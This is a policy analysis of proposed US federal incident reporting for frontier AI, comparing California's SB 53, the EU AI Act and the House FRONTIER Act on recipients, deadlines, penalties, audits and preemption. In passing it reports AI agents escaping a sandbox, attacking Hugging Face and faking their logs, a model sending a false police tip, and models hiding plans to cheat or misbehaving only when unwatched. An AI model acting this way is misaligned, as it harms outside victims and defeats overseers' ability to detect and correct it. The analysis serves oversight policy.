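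### Choosing a federal recipient

Congress would have to choose an agency to receive reports as well as a deadline for them. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that governments should first work out what decisions a report will inform, because those decisions determine how soon it must arrive and what it must contain. An official trying to stop an attack needs to know within hours which computers the AI agents have reached. An official revising a standard for sandboxes can wait two months for a root-cause analysis and would learn little from a hurried first report.

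Sending reports to NIST would suit the official revising the standard. According to CSIS, NIST's AI centre has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. Its staff would therefore often know the model in a report. Companies might also speak more freely to an agency that cannot fine them. But NIST has no emergency staff to send when a report arrives at night, and its testing agreements depend on goodwill. If it began passing reports to prosecutors, companies might become less willing to let it test their models. Neither Cantwell nor Rounds has said publicly that the centre should receive incident reports.

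A regulator that received the reports could demand further documents and punish a company that concealed something. The nearest existing candidate is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. But a company's lawyers would write every report with a lawsuit in mind. In the 1970s, American pilots were similarly reluctant to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA has collected pilots' voluntary reports on the regulator's behalf and removed the names before sharing the reports.

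California's legislature also had to choose which office would handle incident reports. Under an earlier version of SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis, the Attorney General, who enforces the act, would have published the annual summary of incidents. In a later Assembly analysis, the state's emergency office, Cal OES, ran the reporting system. But separating the office that reads reports from the one that sues gives a developer little protection, because Cal OES can send a report to other state agencies.

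A security agency would be the best prepared for an attack in progress. CISA already helps victims respond to cyber incidents, and the White House put a Pentagon official in charge of designing its own disclosure process. The committee aide's point about national security expertise also favours such an agency for reports on biological or nuclear weapons. But if officials classified a report on how agents escaped a sandbox, a rival developer with the same flaw might never hear of it. A security agency would also have little use for a report that a chatbot had given someone fatal medical advice.

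A company might have to report one failure to several agencies. Healey cites the federal government's count of 22 agencies with rules on reporting cyber incidents, of which only three accept another agency's form. If an AI agent broke into a bank, the bank could already have to report to several of these agencies, and an AI law would add a report from the developer. A bill could avoid some of this duplication by naming one agency to receive the reports and requiring it to forward each one, within hours if an attack is under way. The developer would fill in one form, and NIST could still get the technical findings without running an emergency desk.

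Congress would need to add a specific clause to keep entire AI failure reports secret. The Freedom of Information Act already lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but Congress went further in the 2022 cyber-incident law and exempted whole reports from disclosure under the Act. If it exempted AI reports too, it could also require a public account of each serious failure after a fixed period, which California did not do.

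Senate committee jurisdiction may influence the choice of agency as much as any of these arguments. The Commerce Committee oversees NIST and the FTC, while the Homeland Security committee oversees CISA. Cantwell could draft a requirement to report to NIST or the FTC within her own committee, but she would need another chair's cooperation to send the reports to CISA.

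## What happens after a report

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and can also demand access to a model or require the provider to withdraw it. Neither law requires an outside investigation or offers leniency to a company that reports early. Cantwell promises "consequences" in her framework but leaves them for a bill to define. Any reporting duty also gives developers a reason not to look for failures, and the audits Cantwell proposes would only partly remove that incentive.

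### Four uses for a report

American rules on reporting cyber incidents developed without a common purpose. According to a government count that Healey cites, federal agencies collect the reports through 13 forms and 10 websites. Companies must also satisfy state data-breach laws and foreign rules, including one in India that allows only six hours to report. Healey argues that attempts to merge these rules will keep failing until governments work out what they need the information for.

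The information a report should contain depends on its purpose. DFRLab's *Who's Afraid of the SEC?* (2023) explains that state breach laws help consumers protect themselves against identity theft, while most federal rules inform regulators who manage risk. A consumer needs to know which data a thief has taken, but doesn't need a description of the software flaw.

Reports of AI failures have at least four uses:

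| Use | Who needs the report | How soon | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | Victims and officials who can stop the harm | Within hours | Which model is acting, what it has reached, how to stop it |
| Learning | Other developers and the people who write standards | Within weeks or months | The cause, and which safeguards failed |
| Enforcement | A regulator or prosecutor | Before evidence disappears | Who knew what, and when, with records to prove it |
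| Public knowledge | Customers, voters, researchers | Once the developer has fixed the flaw | What happened, who suffered, who was responsible |

One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. An officer following up on the tip needed to know within hours that it was false, so the notice was nearly useless as a warning. An explanation of why the model sent the tip could still help another developer, even a year later.

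The uses of a report can also conflict. A report for other developers can leave out the company's name, but customers and voters need it. An admission that engineers had noticed a problem weeks earlier would help a regulator and might be the most useful part of the report for other developers, but it is also the part a company's lawyers would most want to delete. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the leading developers' industry body, treats its three subjects as separate channels. Separate channels make sense as long as the government can still connect the information it receives through each.

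SB 53 does not suit any of these uses especially well. The legislature wanted warning, but a 15-day reporting deadline is too slow for most emergencies. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* describes the act as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but the "short and plain statement" it requires may contain little. The EU's Code of Practice fits better because it separates a quick first report from a later account of the cause.

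Cantwell has not said which use of the reports matters most to her. Her third principle pairs disclosure with "Oversight and Consequences", which suggests using reports to inform the public and support enforcement. Her first principle would have NIST update its standards regularly as AI evolves, and NIST would need reports detailed enough to learn from to do that.

### Powers and penalties in California

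Cal OES receives incident reports, reviews them and may pass them on. SB 53 gives it no power to demand documents, question engineers, examine a model or order a developer to stop using one. If a report is short and vague, the office can ask for more detail, but the act does not require the developer to answer.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. A court can impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. A company violates the act if it fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to follow its own published framework. Unlike the House's FRONTIER Act, SB 53 does not count each day of delay as a new violation.

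The penalties apply only to large developers, those with revenues above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report its incidents but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue.

A maximum fine of $1 million may not be enough to make companies report. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million in legal fees and lost business, and the state has a one-in-ten chance of discovering an unreported incident. The expected fine for not reporting is then at most $100,000. The fine would have to exceed $50 million for reporting to be cheaper.

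The California Attorney General's power to investigate comes mostly from general state law, which allows subpoenas. Attorney General Rob Bonta issued subpoenas after the Hugging Face attack, and the public-nuisance and deception claims in his lawsuit against OpenAI do not depend on SB 53's penalties.

### Powers and penalties in the EU

The Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to hand over documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if that material is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

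Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. SB 53 gives no California office a comparable power.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

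The Commission can fine a provider that fails to report under Article 55 or gives incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. Missing one of the Code's deadlines is not by itself an offence, because the Code is voluntary. The Commission would have to show that the provider also broke the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

The Commission's power to demand information may matter more than the fines. It can use this power even when lawyers disagree about whether an incident was reportable, as they do about the attack on Hugging Face. In California, an official who receives no report has to rely on a subpoena from the Attorney General.

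### What Cantwell's "consequences" could mean

A bill would have to specify whether developers face consequences for failing to report an incident, for the incident itself, or for both. SB 53 mainly penalizes developers for failing to report or for breaking their own safety commitments. The EU can also fine a provider for managing systemic risks badly, so a company might be fined even if it reports an incident the day it happens.

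A federal law that punished companies only for not reporting a serious AI failure would leave a gap in liability for the failure itself. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without authorisation. That is hard to prove against a company whose AI agents broke in on their own, and Fischer and Presta conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility for such attacks.

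Heavy fines for a failure would make companies reluctant to report it. Congress could reduce this problem by setting a much higher penalty for a concealed failure than for the same failure reported promptly. The committee aide said penalties would depend on the violation, which leaves room for such a scale.

### GovAI's proposals for what should follow

GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It points out that the investigations into the Hugging Face attack were voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires an independent investigation, though the Commission can appoint outside experts if it chooses to evaluate a model.

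Congress would also need to protect the investigators. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board but without the power to issue subpoenas. In 2024 the board reported that avoidable errors by Microsoft had let Chinese hackers into the company's email service. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating an attack on American telephone companies. An act of Congress could give an AI investigation board the power to issue subpoenas and make the board harder for an administration to close.

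GovAI would also specify which data developers must preserve. Anthropic took about two months to find the Philadelphia episode, so investigators could not have reconstructed it if the company had deleted its logs after 30 days. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs, so developers also need a second record that their agents cannot edit. Hoefer writes that voluntary federal guidance from October recommends tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agents did.

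SB 53 has no rule on keeping incident data. The Code of Practice's five-year retention rule helps little if a company deleted the raw logs before anyone noticed the incident. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to GovAI's proposal. Providers must keep automatic logs for at least six months, and Article 73 requires them to tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could hide the incident's cause. Because the EU postponed these rules, neither will have much practical effect before December 2027.

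After Hugging Face announced its breach, the public waited five days to learn whose agents were responsible. Agents could be traced more reliably to the companies that run them if they carried an identifier that outside websites could read. But an agent trying to avoid detection might remove it, so developers would also have to record which outside computers their agents contact. A victim could then ask each company to search its records. Neither law requires this. The Code calls for evidence of a model's involvement, but only after a company has recognised the model as its own.

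A safe harbor would protect a company from some penalties if it reported early and candidly. GovAI recommends piloting such arrangements. Hoefer explains that they are needed because an honest report can show a plaintiff or prosecutor what the company knew and when. Fear of how officials will use a report can deter companies from reporting, even if the fear is exaggerated. The FBI's Brett Leatherman thinks companies misunderstand how the bureau uses incident data, which helps victims as well as investigations (Starks, 2026, *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information*).

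Neither law contains a safe harbor. In California, Cal OES may pass a candid report to other state agencies. In the EU, the Commission might impose a smaller fine if a provider reports early, but this isn't guaranteed.

American law has two models for protecting those who report. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation to NASA within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The 2022 cyber-incident law prevents plaintiffs from using a company's report as evidence in court, but they can still prove the same facts from other records, so the company remains liable for the incident. The second model is better suited to serious AI incidents, because a company that injures someone should not escape liability by reporting it.

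GovAI would also require developers to plan how they will fix failures, and would have someone check that they make the changes. Article 55 of the EU AI Act partly meets this standard by requiring reports to cover possible corrective measures, and the Commission can order changes if it finds a serious systemic risk. California requires no such plan. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board cannot order an airline to make changes, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations the board makes to the department. A similar duty for AI developers would at least create a record when one refuses to make a recommended change.

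The last proposal is to share lessons across the industry, which neither law requires developers to do routinely. California's aggregated annual summary is a weak substitute. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already agreed to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with each other, but developers outside the forum might learn nothing from this. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how the agreement is used unclear.

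### The incentive to look away

Mandatory reporting can discourage a developer from finding its own failures. The argument has five premises:

1. A developer has to report only the failures it knows about.
2. Every report costs the developer something, such as staff time, a lawsuit or lost customers.
3. A developer can reduce the number of reports by preventing failures or by failing to detect them.
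4. Failing to detect them is usually cheaper, at least at first.
5. Outsiders see the same fall in reports either way.

If all five are true, a reporting duty rewards weak monitoring unless something else makes weak monitoring expensive.

Both laws fit the first premise, because their deadlines run from the developer's discovery or awareness. The second premise is weaker in California, where a report can be short and secret. The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because developers have good commercial reasons to monitor their models whatever the law requires. A company that does not monitor its agents may save money for months and then face a lawsuit like OpenAI's, or discover that a model has corrupted its training data.

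Larger fines do not solve the problem, and they can make it worse, because a higher penalty for concealment increases what a company can save by not looking for failures. In the earlier example, a fine above $50 million would make a company report a failure it had found, and reporting would cost $5 million. A company that never looked would owe neither the fine nor the $5 million.

The argument also applies to how developers train their models. Suppose a developer penalises a model in training each time a monitor catches it trying to escape. The model might learn not to try, or it might learn to try only when nobody appears to be watching. Both avoid the penalty, which applies only to attempts the monitor catches. Reports would fall in either case, even if every employee was honest.

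Experiments give this version some support. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they heavily penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it learned to hide the plans and often kept cheating. In the UK institute's replays, the newer Claude models that attacked less often also said more often that they were being tested. But developers train against misbehaviour they detect whether or not a law requires them to report it. A reporting duty would increase this training, but nobody has measured by how much.

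There is also little evidence that legal duties to report make companies look less for failures. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about the three companies its Gemini model had hacked, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Anthropic was slow to detect the false police tip. Neither delay shows that mandatory reporting discourages companies from looking, since no US law clearly required a report of either incident. But Google's delay does show that a company can be slow to disclose a failure when disclosure is voluntary.

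### Audits, whistleblowers and safe harbor

Audits address the first version of the argument by exposing weak monitoring. An auditor can compare a developer's logs with its reports, or stage harmless escapes and count how many the monitors catch. If the monitors miss eight out of ten, officials know that a low number of reports doesn't mean few incidents occurred.

An audit is much less useful if the developer can choose a lenient auditor. Under ARI's August proposal, developers would choose some accredited verifiers, but the government would also assign auditors to them and could order an extra examination when it had cause for concern. In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), advocacy groups called for mandatory, independent audits and complained that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

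Employees can reveal that a company has chosen not to look for problems. An engineer told to switch off a monitor knows about it long before an auditor arrives. But speaking out can cost employees money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The paper adds that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many dangerous decisions about AI are legal.

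SB 53 goes further by protecting employees who warn about dangers even when nothing illegal is involved. Large developers must give employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. However, the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains the company's logging software might not qualify. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential reporting channel open to the public, but it would not protect employees who use it.

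A safe harbor makes reporting less risky for a company, which weakens the second premise. It doesn't help when a company never detects its failures, unless the protection depends on good monitoring. Congress could limit the protection to developers that keep reliable logs and find the failure themselves. A company that learned of an attack from the victim would then not be protected.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists incident reporting, independent verification and whistleblower protection as separate gaps in British regulation. Closing one would not close the others, because an auditor can find a broken monitoring system that no employee has noticed, and an employee can reveal a decision that the company hid from the auditor.

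A model that misbehaves only when it seems safe to do so is harder to deal with, because employees may not know about the misbehavior and the model may behave well throughout an audit. Reports from victims are valuable because they do not depend on the developer's monitoring, but they help only after the model has affected someone outside the company. Better attribution would make these reports more useful by showing victims which company to contact.

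### Whether Cantwell's audits are enough

As the Senate Commerce Committee describes it, the framework requires an independent audit before release in addition to reporting. SB 53 requires reporting but no outside audit. The audit could answer the first version of the incentive argument if NIST's standards required good monitoring and reliable logs. Auditors would then have to examine both, and a developer that chose not to look for failures would fail the audit.

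An audit just before release would come too late for a model that escaped from an earlier test, as the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack did. Cantwell wants standards for development as well as deployment, so continuous testing might help, but testers who examine only the model could miss a weakness in the company's monitoring. A bill could require auditors to test the monitoring during development and to compare the developer's logs with the incidents it has reported.

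The framework addresses the second version less well. More testing creates more chances to catch a model misbehaving, but it also gives the developer more detected failures to train against. As a precaution, auditors could keep some tests secret so that the developer could not train its models to pass them.

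## How a federal reporting duty would fit with state laws and the White House process

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, is the closest thing to a federal reporting law. It would give developers 72 hours to report certain failures, including some that harmed nobody, and would stop states from requiring their own reports. The White House told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, but that demand is not a law. Cantwell wants one federal standard, but her public statements leave open whether it should replace California's reporting rules.

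### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. The bill borrows SB 53's term "critical safety incident" and its four triggers, but drops the injury requirement from two of them. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, any unauthorised change to them or copying of them, and any loss of control. The deception trigger is almost the same as California's. Only the trigger for catastrophic risks that materialise depends on harm.

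Under this definition, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack because its agents plainly escaped its control, regardless of how the faked logs were interpreted. The bill would also cover the theft of a model's weights by a foreign intelligence service. It would probably cover a model that secretly alters its successor's training data, since that would change the successor's weights without the developer's authorisation. The bill would still not cover fatal medical advice from a chatbot.

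The bill does not define loss of control or say how serious it must be, so a cautious lawyer might advise reporting that a coding agent opened a file its user had told it to leave alone. It lets a federal official set the format and contents of reports but does not clearly let that official exempt trivial incidents.

The duty applies to an incident with any "frontier model of such developer", wherever it happens. For example, Anthropic would have been responsible for reporting any loss of control when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5. The bill's only exception for testing covers evaluations designed to elicit deception.

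The 72 hours start when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait to finish an investigation before reporting. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint without a Senate vote. As in California, each report would have to give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The under secretary could also require other information by regulation, including an account of the cause, which Cal OES cannot require.

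Only staff who need to know could read the reports. From 2028 the under secretary would give Congress and the president an anonymised annual summary. The bill exempts outside assessors' reports, but not incident reports, from the Freedom of Information Act, so officials would have to rely on the ordinary exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to withhold those.

After an incident, the under secretary could order a very large developer to undergo an extra assessment by a licensed outside organisation. "Very large" means revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. This partly meets GovAI's proposal for independent investigations, although the under secretary would not have to order an assessment. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development or use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

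A developer that failed to report would face a penalty of up to $1 million, and each further day would count as a new violation. The penalty would apply to every frontier developer, including the smaller ones that must report under SB 53 but cannot be fined under it. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports, and those who did could sue for the penalty alongside the US Attorney General.

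### Changes since the June draft

Obernolte and Trahan had published a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws. The draft gave developers 15 days to report, as California does, and sent the reports to the federal AI standards centre within NIST. It already covered incidents that had caused no actual harm, but it did not list deception by a model as a trigger for reporting, and it applied only to companies with revenue above $50 million.

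The July bill shortened the reporting deadline, added deception to the incidents that must be reported and removed the revenue threshold for reporting. It is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI said that the agents that had attacked Hugging Face were its own. A 15-day deadline would have been hard to defend that week, though the timing does not prove that the attack caused the changes.

The July bill drops a provision in the June draft that would have forbidden AI companies to retaliate against employees who lawfully reported violations of federal AI law.

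Both the June draft and the July bill would override state laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support a bill that did so. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, with its hacking abilities, had motivated her to join. The June draft would have suspended for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, including SB 53's reporting rule. The July bill covers only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. It has no end date, so it would override SB 53's reporting rule permanently.

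### The bill and Cantwell's framework

| Point | Cantwell's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Six principles | A House bill |
| Reportable events | "Serious failures", including unsafe recursive self-improvement | Four defined triggers |
| Is harm necessary? | Left for a bill | Only for the catastrophic-risk trigger |
| Who receives reports | Left for a bill | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department |
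| Deadline | Left for a bill | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Penalty for not reporting | Possibly civil or criminal | Civil, up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Safety standards | NIST writes them | Developers write their own frameworks, subject to federal minimum requirements |
| Outside audits | Before a covered model's release | Annual for large developers, with continuing assessment of very large ones |
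| State laws | Not among the six principles | Overrides state rules on the same subjects |

The two proposals differ most on standards and audits. Cantwell's audit would come before a model's release, while under the FRONTIER Act a developer could release a model months before its annual audit.

The House bill's reporting rules mostly fill gaps that Cantwell left. The bill does not mention self-improvement, but it would cover some cases of it. For example, a model changing its own weights without permission would count as an unauthorised modification, but a company that had approved each step would have nothing to report. Cantwell could adopt the bill's four triggers and add a few events specific to self-improvement, such as a training run that nobody approved.

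She could also have reports sent to the under secretary it proposes without much trouble in the Senate. That official would work in the Commerce Department, which also houses NIST, so her committee would probably keep control of the bill. Using a new office would also avoid turning NIST into an enforcement agency.

### The White House process

In October President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose any incident with their models at once and to repair the damage quickly. At its first formal meeting a few days later, according to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a way for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

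The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate advanced agents. The agencies define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Anthropic's visa applications appear to meet this definition.

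The definition excludes actions that come mainly from an attacker. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, that is a more familiar kind of security problem. Investigators would sometimes struggle to tell whether an action came mainly from the attacker, since an agent might read a malicious page and then do something that wasn't in the hidden instructions.

This wording would improve the FRONTIER Act, which leaves loss of control undefined. The word "significant" would exclude the case of the agent that opened one wrong file, although officials would still have to explain what counts as significant. The wording would also suit Cantwell's framework, because her example of self-improvement also depends on a model acting without human instruction.

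Under the practices, companies should also find an incident's root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. The practices set up channels for companies to share what they learn, including from near misses, with the three agencies. These steps go further than SB 53 requires, but they are voluntary.

The task force's statement sounds stronger than it legally is, because a White House body can't impose a reporting duty on private companies unless an act of Congress gives the government that power. A developer that kept quiet would risk political trouble more than a fine. In October the White House and several leading developers also released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Londono (2026) describes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a voluntary path towards self-regulation. If a company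 publicly promised to disclose incidents and then hid one, the FTC might be able to treat the promise as deceptive, but that is a slow and indirect way to enforce reporting.

In early November, Hoefer said the government was still building its reporting process. Unlike with a bill, officials can start using the process without waiting for Congress, but Trump or a later president could abandon it at any time.

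If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act while Michael's process continued, a developer might have to report the same escape to both the Commerce Department and the Pentagon. The reports would not always overlap, because the task force is also interested in jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, and many of these would not be reportable under the FRONTIER Act. A Cantwell bill could prevent double reporting by making one report satisfy both departments and requiring the one that receives it to forward it to the other.

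### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with SB 53 and counts incident reporting among the main subjects of all three laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York and Illinois both require reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Both states use essentially the same definition of an incident as California, so their shorter deadline does not make more incidents reportable.

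Both states allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. The forum suggests that the June draft's penalties, which also accrued daily, might be weaker than the states' in one respect. The draft capped the penalty for a continuing violation at $1 million a day, whereas the state laws do not clearly cap what a company might owe for several violations on the same day. For a single late report, however, a daily penalty soon becomes much larger than anything the states allow.

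At present a developer can meet all three ordinary deadlines by filing within 72 hours. It still has to send separate reports, but much of the information will be the same.

### How California could accept a federal report

SB 53 allows for a federal reporting rule. Cal OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The federal rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require reports to California.

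A developer that wants to use the designated federal rule declares this to Cal OES. It then complies with California's reporting section to the extent that it complies with the federal rule. Breaking the federal rule also violates SB 53, and California's Attorney General can seek a penalty if the violator is a large developer. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

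A Cantwell bill could use this clause to avoid duplicate reports without overriding California's law. The bill would need to cover at least the four types of incident in SB 53, with deadlines no longer than SB 53's 15 days and 24 hours. Developers could then send one report to the federal recipient. The bill should also require that recipient to send California a copy, because otherwise Cal OES might know less about incidents than it does now.

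The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would probably qualify, since the bill covers more incidents than SB 53 and sets a shorter deadline. The bill's sponsors could have spared companies a second report in California without preempting state law. But the clause would not exempt companies from reporting to New York or Illinois, and Cal OES may decline to designate a federal rule even if it meets the conditions.

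Designation could also be temporary. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended expanding incident reporting. If the state did so and its requirements went further than the federal rule, the two might no longer be equivalent, and developers would have to report to Cal OES again.

The clause also covers guidance, so Cal OES could designate the October practices from NIST and the security agencies. A developer that chose to rely on them would then be legally bound by practices that are otherwise voluntary. But Hoefer does not mention a reporting deadline in the practices, and without one they would hardly be equivalent to SB 53.

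### What the FRONTIER Act would override

The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in its three subjects. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers existing laws. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because they date from January 2026. It would probably lose that argument, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. Congress could avoid a lawsuit over this question by deleting "new" from the clause.

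The clause also covers more companies than the federal reporting duty. Only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to report to the under secretary, but states could not require incident reports about any "AI model". If a smaller model caused a serious cyberattack, its developer would have no federal duty to report it, and California could not require a report either. The under secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so this gap could become serious as training becomes more efficient and smaller models become more capable.

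The ban on state rules could also create a gap in reporting, because it has no delayed start, while the under secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set up the reporting system. For up to six months, states might be unable to enforce their reporting laws while developers had no federal office to report to. A bill could fix this by keeping state duties in force until the federal system opens.

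States would keep their general laws, including those on consumer protection and crime. The public-nuisance claim in California's lawsuit against OpenAI would therefore probably survive, because it is not based on a law aimed at AI developers. States could also still protect children from harmful AI and set conditions for the AI systems they buy. California might require incident reports from companies that sell AI to the state, but the requirement would not apply to developers without state contracts.

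### The dispute over preemption

The libertarian Cato Institute reviewed Cantwell's framework two days after she published it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) accepts that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it is "a unifying, preemptive statute". He argues that a regulatory patchwork has proved costly, confusing and self-defeating for other digital technologies.

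Obernolte and Trahan also stress that state laws leave some people unprotected. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they write that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50, so protection should not depend on where someone lives. This is a good argument for a federal reporting duty, but it does not by itself justify stopping states from requiring more, since a federal minimum would also protect people in every state.

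A coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for such a minimum on 16 September, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups want strong federal standards that states may exceed, and they warn Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act.

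ARI's president, Brad Carson, had already opposed the June draft, calling the preemption of state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, 2026). The draft's supporters said that its standards on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers belonged at the federal level, and that state attorneys general could still enforce them.

Cato's concern about cost has limited force for incident reporting today. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the fear of a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality" because the states that have acted are in effect setting national standards. The three reporting laws support this, since they share one basic definition and have two deadlines between them. But this could change quickly. If ten states each defined loss of control differently, a developer's lawyers would have to apply all ten definitions in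 the first three days of an emergency, when its engineers should be concentrating on the failure.

The FRONTIER Act's definition is wider than California's, so in the short term more incidents would reach a government under the federal bill than under SB 53. The coalition's argument does not depend on state laws being stronger now, and the groups have more reason to worry about later years. California began reconsidering its definition within months of the Hugging Face attack, while Congress has not yet passed any reporting law for frontier AI. If a new type of failure appeared in 2029 and the federal definition missed it, no state could require companies to report it.

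Congress could limit that risk and still give companies a single form. It could preempt state rules for only a few years, as the June draft did, so that Congress would have to revisit the definition. It could also let states add reportable events but require them to accept the federal report for any event already on the federal list. A developer would then need a separate state report only for events the state had added.

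### Cantwell's own position

Cantwell has long supported a federal standard but opposed the broadest attempts to block state laws. In 2025 she criticized a proposed five-year moratorium on state AI regulation, calling it "just another giveaway to tech companies" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. The proposal would have suspended state rules without replacing them with a federal standard, so we can't infer from her opposition how she would vote on a bill that replaced SB 53 with something stronger.

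In January 2026, Cantwell said that a federal standard was important but had to strike the "right balance" with state consumer laws, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bipartisan pair of senators acknowledge need for federal AI standard* (2026). SB 53's reporting rule is not a consumer law in the usual sense, so her statement leaves her room to let federal law override it. In March, when the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens, she said she was "committed to developing a federal standard that works". AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026) notes that she did not endorse the White House's provisions.

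In September, other senators, including John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would go further. It would override state AI laws, require developers to guard against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. The senators had not published any text when Stan (2026) summarised Reuters' reporting on the talks in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

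Preemption of state laws is one of the few things Cantwell can offer Republicans in exchange for a mandatory reporting duty. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must survive the veto of a president whose administration prefers light regulation. Trump would have little reason to sign a bill that left every state law in place, but replacing those laws with a weak federal duty would lose the support of the groups that signed the September letter.
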